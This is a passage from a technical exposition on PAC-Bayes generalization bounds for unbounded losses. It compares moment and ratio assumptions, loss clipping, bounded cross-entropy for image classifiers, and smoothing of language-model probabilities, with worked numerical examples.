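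Cortes and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on the risk. We can compute the lower bound because it contains the second moment of the sample, but the upper bound contains the true second moment, which is unknown.

The input-gradient bound of Casado and colleagues goes one step up this chain and then stops at two constants. One is the factor C in their limit on the CGF, which multiplies the average squared length of the input gradient. The other is a ceiling G on that squared length, which they need for a second PAC-Bayes bound that limits the true average. Write Ĝ(ρ) for the average on the training sample and k for (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1). The result is

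L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(2C·Ĝ(ρ)·k + √2·C·G·k^(3/2)).

The average squared gradient on test images was 519 for their network with an L2 penalty. With their estimate of C = 0.005, n = 10,000 and a divergence of 100 (optimistic for a network), the bound adds 0.38 if G = 10,000 and 0.95 if G = 100,000.

The ceiling G is easier to find than C, because we can derive it from a given network's weights. C is a property of the data distribution. Casado and colleagues note that a finite C exists when the data have a strictly log-concave density, such as a Gaussian. Such a density has a single peak, which seems unlikely for photographs of ten kinds of object. A small separate cluster of inputs is enough to rule out a finite C. Suppose one message in a million comes from such a cluster, and the loss is constant within each cluster but 10,000 higher in the rare one. The gradient is then zero on every message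 while the variance of the loss is 100, so no finite C works.

Zhang and colleagues estimate their constant K from the training data and put the estimate straight into the bound. They use predictors drawn from the prior, which are independent of the training examples. The posterior is fitted to those examples, so its losses on them tend to be too low. Using the prior avoids this error, but the estimate is still not guaranteed to be an upper limit on K. The definition of K also averages over the prior for one example at a time, as in the 2016 bound of Germain and colleagues, and the linear-regression counterexample to that bound also contradicts the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

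### Assuming a ratio instead of a size

Another approach is to assume something about the shape of the loss distribution and nothing about its scale. Suppose that for some known number κ,

E[loss²] ≤ κ·L(h)².

The second-moment inequality gives Λ_h(t) ≤ t²S(h)/2. For a fixed predictor, Markov's inequality with the best t then shows that L(h) − L̂(h) reaches a with probability at most exp(−na²/(2S(h))). Setting this equal to δ, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

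L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2S(h)·ln(1/δ)/n) ≤ L̂(h) + L(h)·√(2κ·ln(1/δ)/n).

The risk is now on both sides. If the last square root is below 1, we can solve for it:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) / (1 − √(2κ·ln(1/δ)/n)).

The best t depends on the unknown S(h) but not on the sample, so we can use it in the proof without knowing its value. Once we have κ, we can compute everything in the final formula. Since κ has no units, it is the same whether errors are measured in minutes or hours.

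If a predictor's errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the squared error has κ = 3 whatever their variance. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk is then at most 1.155 times the empirical risk. If we used the full Gaussian assumption, the chi-squared distribution would give a factor of 1.078. The table shows the factor for other values of κ.

| κ | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
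| 3 | 1.155 | 1.044 | 1.014 |
| 30 | 1.74 | 1.155 | 1.044 |
| 300 | No finite bound | 1.74 | 1.155 |

The assumption works because it prevents rare losses from making up most of the risk. It implies that a loss of at least L(h)/2 occurs with probability at least 1/(4κ), which is 1 in 12 for κ = 3. A loss that equals M with probability p and is otherwise 0 has κ = 1/p, so any fixed κ rules it out once p is small enough. We can't check κ on a sample, because a rare loss like the 500,000 from the start of this section would raise κ from 3 to about 111,000 but usually wouldn't appear in the data.

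The assumption fits classification poorly. A 0-or-1 loss with error rate L has E[loss²] = L, so κ = 1/L. A filter with a 5% error rate has κ = 20, and one with a 0.1% error rate has κ = 1,000, so the condition gets harder to meet as the filter improves.

For the log-loss of neural networks, κ varies less than the variance does. The test losses and variances that Casado and colleagues report for their four networks give κ = 9.5 for ordinary training, 10.2 with the L2 penalty, 1.4 for shuffled labels and 1 for zero weights. A single κ of 11 would cover all four, although their variances range from 0 to 12.6. Multiplying the output weights by a large factor leaves κ roughly constant, while the variance grows without limit as the factor increases. The four κ values are estimates from test images, so they make κ = 11 plausible but don't prove it.

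Vapnik used a condition of this type in a book that first appeared in Russian in 1979. It requires the p-th root of E[loss^p] to be at most τ·L(h) for every function in the class, for some p > 1. With p = 2, this is the condition above with κ = τ². Vapnik reports that the standard parametric regression models satisfy it with τ between 1.35 (uniform errors, κ = 1.8) and 2.45 (Laplace errors, κ = 6). Vapnik's bound for N functions also divides the empirical risk by 1 minus a multiple of √((ln N + ln n + ln(24/δ))/n). It is much looser for a single predictor, with a factor of about 3.5 for p = 3 in the Gaussian example with n = 1,000, compared with 1.155.

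Cortes and colleagues say that Vapnik's proofs of these moment bounds "seem to be incorrect", and they give new proofs with slightly different constants. The short derivation above for one predictor doesn't rely on either set of proofs.

### From one predictor to a posterior

To cover every posterior, the condition has to hold for every predictor with the same κ. We can then apply the change of measure to

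φ(h) = n·(s·(1 − L̂(h)/L(h)) − s²κ/2)

for a fixed s > 0. The average of exp(φ(h)) over samples is at most 1 for each h, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

E_ρ[L̂(h)/L(h)] ≥ 1 − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(ns) − sκ/2.

With κ = 3, n = 10,000, a divergence of 100 and a good s, the right-hand side is 0.75. If all the predictors in the posterior had the same risk, that risk would be at most 1.33 times the empirical risk.

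In general the risks differ, so the average of L̂(h)/L(h) over the posterior is not L̂(ρ)/L(ρ). A predictor with a small posterior probability and an enormous risk hardly affects the average ratio but can dominate L(ρ). We can correct for this by reweighting the posterior in proportion to L(h), which makes the average ratio exactly L̂(ρ)/L(ρ). The bound then contains the divergence of the reweighted posterior from the prior, which depends on the unknown risks. In the reply-time example, where the risks within the posterior vary by about 7%, reweighting changes the divergence by less than 1, but we need w* to calculate that change. So besides κ and the KL term, we need some limit on how much the risk varies within the posterior.

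Linear regression avoids this problem. In *Robust linear least squares regression*, Audibert and Catoni (2011) applied PAC-Bayes arguments to truncated differences between the losses of two predictors. Their guarantees depend on δ only through ln(1/δ) and don't require the outcomes to have exponential moments. They bound the excess risk of the fitted weights over the best linear predictor, but not the risk itself.

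Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, built on their method and proved a result that does. Suppose that for every linear combination of the d inputs and the outcome, the fourth moment is at most κ times the square of the second. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector w satisfies

L̂(w) ≥ (1 − 7·√(κ·(d + 1 + 2·ln(2/δ))/n))·L(w).

The factor is the same for every w, so the inequality also holds for the averages over any posterior. There is no limit on ‖w‖, no KL divergence and no prior in the result, although the proof uses both a prior and a posterior:

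1. Rescale the data so that every direction has second moment 1.
2. Take as the prior a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 1/(d + 1) in each direction, and as the posterior the same Gaussian centred on a vector v of length 1. The divergence is (d + 1)/2 for every such v.
3. Show that averaging over the posterior gives nearly the same answer as v itself. This requires shrinking the largest observations, which can only lower the sample average and is therefore safe for a lower limit.

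The rescaling depends on the unknown data distribution, which is allowed because the prior has to be independent of the sample but does not have to be known.

For the 50 reply-time weights and Gaussian data, κ = 3. The theorem limits the risk to 1.10 times the empirical risk with a million messages, 1.41 times with 100,000, and 13.6 times with 10,000. The true factor at n = 10,000 is about 1.16 for exactly Gaussian data, and the constant 7 accounts for most of the difference. Even so, this bound converges for squared error with unconstrained weights, where the general theorem with a Gaussian prior added more than 206 square minutes at every n.

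The drawback is that κ must now cover every direction, including single inputs. If one input is 1 for one message in 500 and 0 otherwise, κ is at least 500, and the theorem gives no finite bound with fewer than about 1.4 million messages.

### A learning rule without a certificate

Suppose that nobody can supply any of these constants. In the general theorem with λ fixed, the unknown term Ψ(λ, n) depends on neither the sample nor the posterior, so it raises the bound by the same amount for every posterior. Only L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ matters for comparing them. Let ρ_λ be the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to π(h)·exp(−λL̂(h)). Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

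L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ − (1/λ)·ln E_π[exp(−λL̂(h))].

The last term is the same for every ρ, so the left-hand side is smallest at ρ = ρ_λ. We can therefore find the posterior with the best guarantee without computing the guarantee's value.

There is some justification for using it. If we average over samples instead of applying Markov's inequality, then for every distribution ρ fixed in advance,

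E_S[L(ρ_λ)] ≤ L(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + Ψ(λ, n))/λ.

On average, then, the Gibbs posterior does almost as well as the best fixed trade-off between risk and divergence if Ψ/λ is small. We don't know whether it is, because Ψ depends on the missing constant. The constant also affects the choice of λ. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the best λ is proportional to 1/σ, so if σ is wrong by a factor of 10, λ is too.

The reply-time regression shows that restricting λ to values where the theorem applies can be the wrong choice. With a Gaussian prior and squared error, the mean of the Gibbs posterior is the ridge regression estimate, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. With σπ = 1, Ψ is finite only for λ below 0.5. With 10,000 messages and λ at that limit, the Gibbs posterior has a risk of about 31, which is worse than always predicting the average. At λ = 100, where Ψ is infinite,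 its risk is 1.25, and at λ = 5,000 it is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1.

In other cases, a large λ is the problem. Suppose two predictors have equal prior probability. The first always has a loss of 1. The second has a loss of 0 except on one message in 10,000, where its loss is 100,000, so its risk is 10. About 90% of samples of 1,000 messages contain no large loss. On those samples, with λ = √n ≈ 32, the Gibbs posterior puts practically all its weight on the second predictor. The inequality above still holds, but it gives almost no guarantee because Ψ/λ is 9.97.

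A term for the variability of each predictor, as in the posterior of Casado and colleagues, would steer the learner away from erratic predictors. With this term, the minimiser is no longer a Gibbs posterior, and we can't find it without knowing ψ(h, t) at least roughly. In their gradient-based version, the unknown C only sets the strength of a penalty on the gradients. A practitioner would tune that strength anyway, so the rule can still be used, though without the guarantee.

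Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that such objectives work in practice. They trained networks by minimising a bound that contains their estimated K, and test accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary training with carefully tuned regularisation. These results don't support the bound as a guarantee. In all experiments they kept t = λ/n between 0.5 and 10, so the term tK doesn't shrink as n grows. When minimising the bound didn't fit the training data fully, they added a second stage that minimised the training loss alone.

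Most people would choose λ on held-out data. In the regression example, 1,000 held-out messages are easily enough to distinguish a risk of 31 from one of 1.25. In the example with two predictors, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 messages contain no large loss, and we would then still choose the erratic predictor.

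## Making the loss bounded by design

Most people who compute PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the unknown constant by replacing the original loss with a bounded one, or by altering the model so that its loss can't exceed a known value. The classical bounds then apply and we can compute every term, but they bound a different quantity from the original risk.

### Clipping the loss

Choose a number B in advance and count every loss above B as B. The clipped loss lies in [0, B], so the Langford–Seeger bound applies after division by B. Let L_B(ρ) be the average clipped loss on new data. Clipping can only lower a loss, so

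L_B(ρ) ≤ L(ρ).

An upper limit on L_B(ρ) gives no upper limit on L(ρ), because losses above B can add any amount to the risk. But a lower limit on L_B(ρ) is also a lower limit on L(ρ). The Langford–Seeger bound gives both limits on L_B(ρ), since the binary divergence excludes values that are too low as well as values that are too high.

Take the reply-time predictor that is usually off by about a minute, and suppose that one message in 100,000 gets its reply a week late, which gives an error of 10,000 minutes. These late replies add 1,000 square minutes to the risk and bring it to 1,001. About 90% of samples of 10,000 messages contain no late reply, and the empirical risk is then about 1. With a divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05, such a sample gives the following results, in square minutes:

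| Clipping level B | Clipped risk | Upper limit on the clipped risk | Lower limit on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 113 | 0.00 |
| 100 million | 1,001 | 1.08 million | 0.00 |

Every limit in the table is correct, but the 3.2 in the second row is not a limit on the risk. A reader who takes it for one will expect a root-mean-square error below 1.8 minutes, when the true value is 32 minutes. Only the last row counts the late replies in full, and its limit is too high to be useful.

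The clipped guarantee limits how often large errors occur. With B = 100, a clipped risk of at most 3.2 means that at most 3.2% of predictions are off by 10 minutes or more. We get a tighter limit by bounding this frequency directly, using a loss of 1 for an error of at least 10 minutes and 0 otherwise. The sample contains no such errors, so the Langford–Seeger bound limits their frequency to 1.1%. To limit their contribution to the risk as well, we would need to control a moment of the loss, as in the bounds that split the loss at a threshold.

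### Image classifiers

For a classifier, the 0-or-1 loss is often the one the user cares about, so certifying it gives up nothing. But it is hard to train on, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves its number of mistakes unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Practitioners instead train with the log-loss, usually called cross-entropy in this field. This loss is unbounded because the network can give the correct class a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

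The classical bounds hold for every posterior at once, however the learner found it, so we can find a posterior with one loss and certify it with another. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did this for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, trained on only 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

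1. They trained each network in the ordinary way, with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy).
2. They centred a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights and a Gaussian prior on the random weights from which training had started. They then adjusted the posterior to minimise the average logistic loss plus a penalty for the KL divergence.
3. They drew 150,000 networks from the final posterior to estimate its average 0-or-1 error on the training images, and put this estimate into the Langford–Seeger bound. A second confidence parameter of 0.01 covers the error from using a finite number of draws.

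The logistic loss in the first two steps is also unbounded, but it is used only to find the posterior, and the bound in the third step uses only the 0-or-1 error. The certified error rates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the random networks misclassified about 3% of test images. When Dziugaite and Roy gave the images random labels, the bound was 1.35, which is vacuous, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict.

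Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, put a ceiling on the training loss too, so that they could minimise a valid bound on it. They replace any predicted probability below 0.00001 with 0.00001 before taking the logarithm. The loss then never exceeds ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5, and dividing by 11.5 brings it into [0, 1]. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 10⁻²⁰ pays 11.5 instead of 46. After training, they certify the 0-or-1 error separately. The best certificates for their convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, now with all ten classes, are:

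| Images | Where the prior is centred | Certified error | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random weights | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | Weights trained on half of the training images | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR10 | Weights trained on 70% of the training images | 16.7% | 14.8% |

For the first network, the certificate for the bounded cross-entropy is 1.67 after we undo the division by 11.5. This is only slightly better than the 2.30 that guessing gives, whereas the certified error of 21.7% is far below the 90% for guessing.

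The certificates improve greatly when the learner trains the prior on part of the data and computes the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, object that such certificates are usually close to what one would get by training only on the first part, testing on the second, and applying a standard inequality. The CIFAR10 network in the table is an example. Its posterior hardly moved from the prior (the divergence is about 0.0003 per image), and the prior's centre misclassifies 14.9% of test images. If the centre had the same error rate on the 15,000 images that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues kept for the bound, this kind of test would certify 15.7% at the same confidence, which is better than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7%.

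Progress has been slow without a trained prior. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) certify an error of at most 31.5% on MNIST for a fully connected network, compared with the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached with a network of the same shape. On CIFAR10, García-Pérez and colleagues certify 73.8% for a small network with 9,946 weights. They describe this as the first certificate below the 90% error of random guessing with a prior that uses no data. Their certificate for a network with 315,722 weights is 75.8%, and those for their larger networks aren't useful.

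Their experiments also show that the choice of training loss affects the certificate. On MNIST, the posterior with the lowest bound on the bounded cross-entropy (0.165, on a scale from 0 to 1) had a certified error of 35.6%, while another with a slightly higher bound, 0.167, had a certified error of 33.5%. García-Pérez and colleagues noticed that the training error was roughly proportional to the cross-entropy, and used this ratio to make the training objective track the error bound. With this objective, the first method's certified error fell from 35.6% to 32.5%, while its cross-entropy bound rose from 0.165 to 0.205.

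### Language models and smoothed probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The standard measure of its quality is the average log-loss, or negative log-likelihood, on the token that did come next. A 0-or-1 loss cannot replace this measure, because many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, so even an excellent model often fails to guess the exact next token.

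Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, considered the usual assumptions and rejected them. They see no well-understood tail behaviour for this loss. A separate ceiling for each predictor does exist, since a model accepts only finitely many inputs, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to use. They changed the model instead. If p is the original model's probability for a token and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the smoothed model gives that token the probability

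(1 − α)·p + α/V,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. No token's probability is below α/V, so the loss never exceeds

log₂(V/α) bits.

With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the largest possible loss is log₂(500,000) = 18.9 bits and the smallest is 0.15 bits, so the loss lies in an interval of length 18.8 bits. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

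Smoothed probabilities add up to 1, so a user can run the smoothed model, and the bound limits its actual log-loss. Clipping raises every small probability to a floor, as in the bounded cross-entropy. The probabilities can then add up to more than 1, in which case the clipped loss is not the log-loss of any model.

The original model may still be much worse than the smoothed one. If it gives probability zero to a token that turns up once in a million, its risk is infinite, while the same mistake adds about 0.00002 bits to the smoothed model's risk. However, smoothing never raises the loss on a token by more than log₂(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.15 bits for α = 0.1. As with clipping, a lower bound on the smoothed model's risk therefore gives a lower bound on the original model's risk, after we subtract 0.15 bits.

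With a ceiling in place, Lotfi and colleagues use a simple bound for a single model h, with the penalty ln(1/π(h)) from the first section:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Here Δ is the length of the interval and m is the number of training documents. They count documents rather than tokens because the tokens within one document are not independent. Their prior gives more probability to models with shorter descriptions, so the penalty is roughly the size of the compressed model. Because they encode α as part of the model, they can choose its best value after training.

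With Δ = 18.8, the penalty stays below 1 bit per token only if the compressed model takes up no more than about one bit for every 120 documents. To get anywhere near this, Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of the language model GPT-2 in which only a small set of numbers could change. For the version with 124 million weights, the results in bits per token were:

| Model | Certified loss | Loss on new text |
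|---|---|---|
| Their most compressible version | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The certificate for the compressible model is better than guessing, but the model is far worse than the ordinary one and often writes ungrammatical text. Compression raises the loss by over 6 bits per token, while smoothing with α = 0.1 adds at most 0.15. Larger versions, with up to 849 million weights, had certificates between 11.95 and 12.10.

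### Tokens instead of documents

A bound that counts tokens has far more data to work with. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) introduced such a bound, which allows tokens to depend on earlier ones, along with a method for tuning α. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, made it tighter. They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, close to the best split of a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Let C be the size of the stored model in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. If we round each weight to 3 bits, C is 0.104, which they round to 1/9. Their bound is

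risk of the smoothed, rounded model ≤ training loss of the original model + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

The number Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and we can compute it from the training data. We could not do this for an unbounded loss, as the third section showed, but smoothing limits how much a rare token can add. For V = 50,000 the four added terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10 nats, or 1.8 in total. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing.

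The term √(2C) is the price of smoothing, and Finzi and colleagues call it pessimistic. We can check this directly. Smoothing raises the training loss by at most ln(1/(1 − α)), and the ceiling contributes C·ln(V/α) instead of C·ln V. The total cost is

ln(1/(1 − α)) + C·ln(1/α),

which is smallest at α = C/(1 + C), the value that they recommend. For C = 1/9 this gives α = 0.1 and a cost of 0.36 nats instead of 0.47. The difference is greater for smaller C. At C = 0.001 the exact cost is 0.008, whereas √(2C) is 0.045. Finzi and colleagues expect √(2C) to dominate the gap for very large models and suggest that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss could remove it. Using the exact minimum already does most of this, because it shrinks almost in proportion to C.

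They computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight, leaving out the largest model because the rounding failed. Both the bound and the training loss improved as the models grew. The terms C·ln V and √(2C) made up most of the gap between them and did not shrink with size, since C is the same for every model in the comparison.

Rounding to 3 or 4 bits changes a model much less than Lotfi and colleagues' compression does, so the certified model is close to one that people would use. But the guarantee covers a narrower kind of new data. It bounds the expected loss on a freshly drawn next token given the tokens that precede it in the training text, averaged over all positions in that text. A model that predicts well after these contexts might do worse after contexts from new documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization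 Bounds on Larger Language Models* defends this measure by arguing that many different tokens can follow a typical context, so memorising the one that did isn't enough for a good bound. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that such a guarantee extends to whole texts, but acknowledge that nobody has fully explained the connection.

A later paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), uses the same smoothed loss with the same ceiling, log₂(V/α).

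### Assuming a ceiling instead of building one

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, study how to train a small language model on worked solutions written by a larger one. Their PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the negative log-likelihood never exceeds a number τ for any weights that the posterior can produce, and its main term grows like √τ. They justify the assumption by "length normalization or probability lower bounds". Length normalization alone doesn't bound the loss, because a single token with a probability near zero can make the average over a text arbitrarily large. A lower limit on the probabilities is sufficient, and smoothing guarantees one, but the PAC-Bayes bound then applies to the smoothed model.

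A known limit on the data sometimes caps the loss without changing the loss function or the model. The condition of Lemire Paquin and colleagues covers both absolute error and cross-entropy. Changing a classifier's scores by some amount changes its cross-entropy by at most √2 times that amount, and when all the scores are zero, the cross-entropy is the same for every label. For a linear classifier whose inputs have a known maximum length, a Gaussian prior with small enough variance therefore gives a finite bound on the original loss.

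### What the user learns

| What changes | Example | What the guarantee covers | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | Clipping at B | Average clipped loss of the same predictors | Nothing more, since the user chooses B |
| The loss | 0-or-1 error of a network trained with cross-entropy | Error rate of the same random network | Nothing more |
| The model | Smoothing a language model | Log-loss of the smoothed and usually compressed model | V and α |
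| Neither | A ceiling for each predictor, a tail condition or a moment | Risk of the original predictors for the original loss | Limits on the data, or a constant that depends on the data distribution |

For log-loss, smoothing the model is the best of these options if the user is willing to run the smoothed model, because the guarantee then covers the model in use and the loss the user cares about. Smoothing bounds the log-loss because the next token is one of V known possibilities. In regression, changing the predictor can't bound the squared error unless we also know a range for the outcomes.

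For the reply-time problem, the remaining options are to change the loss or make an assumption, and a user can combine them. Suppose we give half of δ to the clipped risk with B = 100 and half to the frequency of errors above 10 minutes. The upper limits are still about 3.2 square minutes for the clipped risk and 1.1% for the frequency. The true risk equals the clipped risk plus that frequency times the average amount by which the losses from those errors exceed 100. It is therefore below 20.4, the risk of always predicting the average, as long as the average excess is below about 1,580 square minutes, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 41 minutes on the messages with errors above 10 minutes. As with σ, only someone who knows how late replies can be can judge whether this assumption holds. It fails if one reply in 100,000 is a week late and there are no other large errors.
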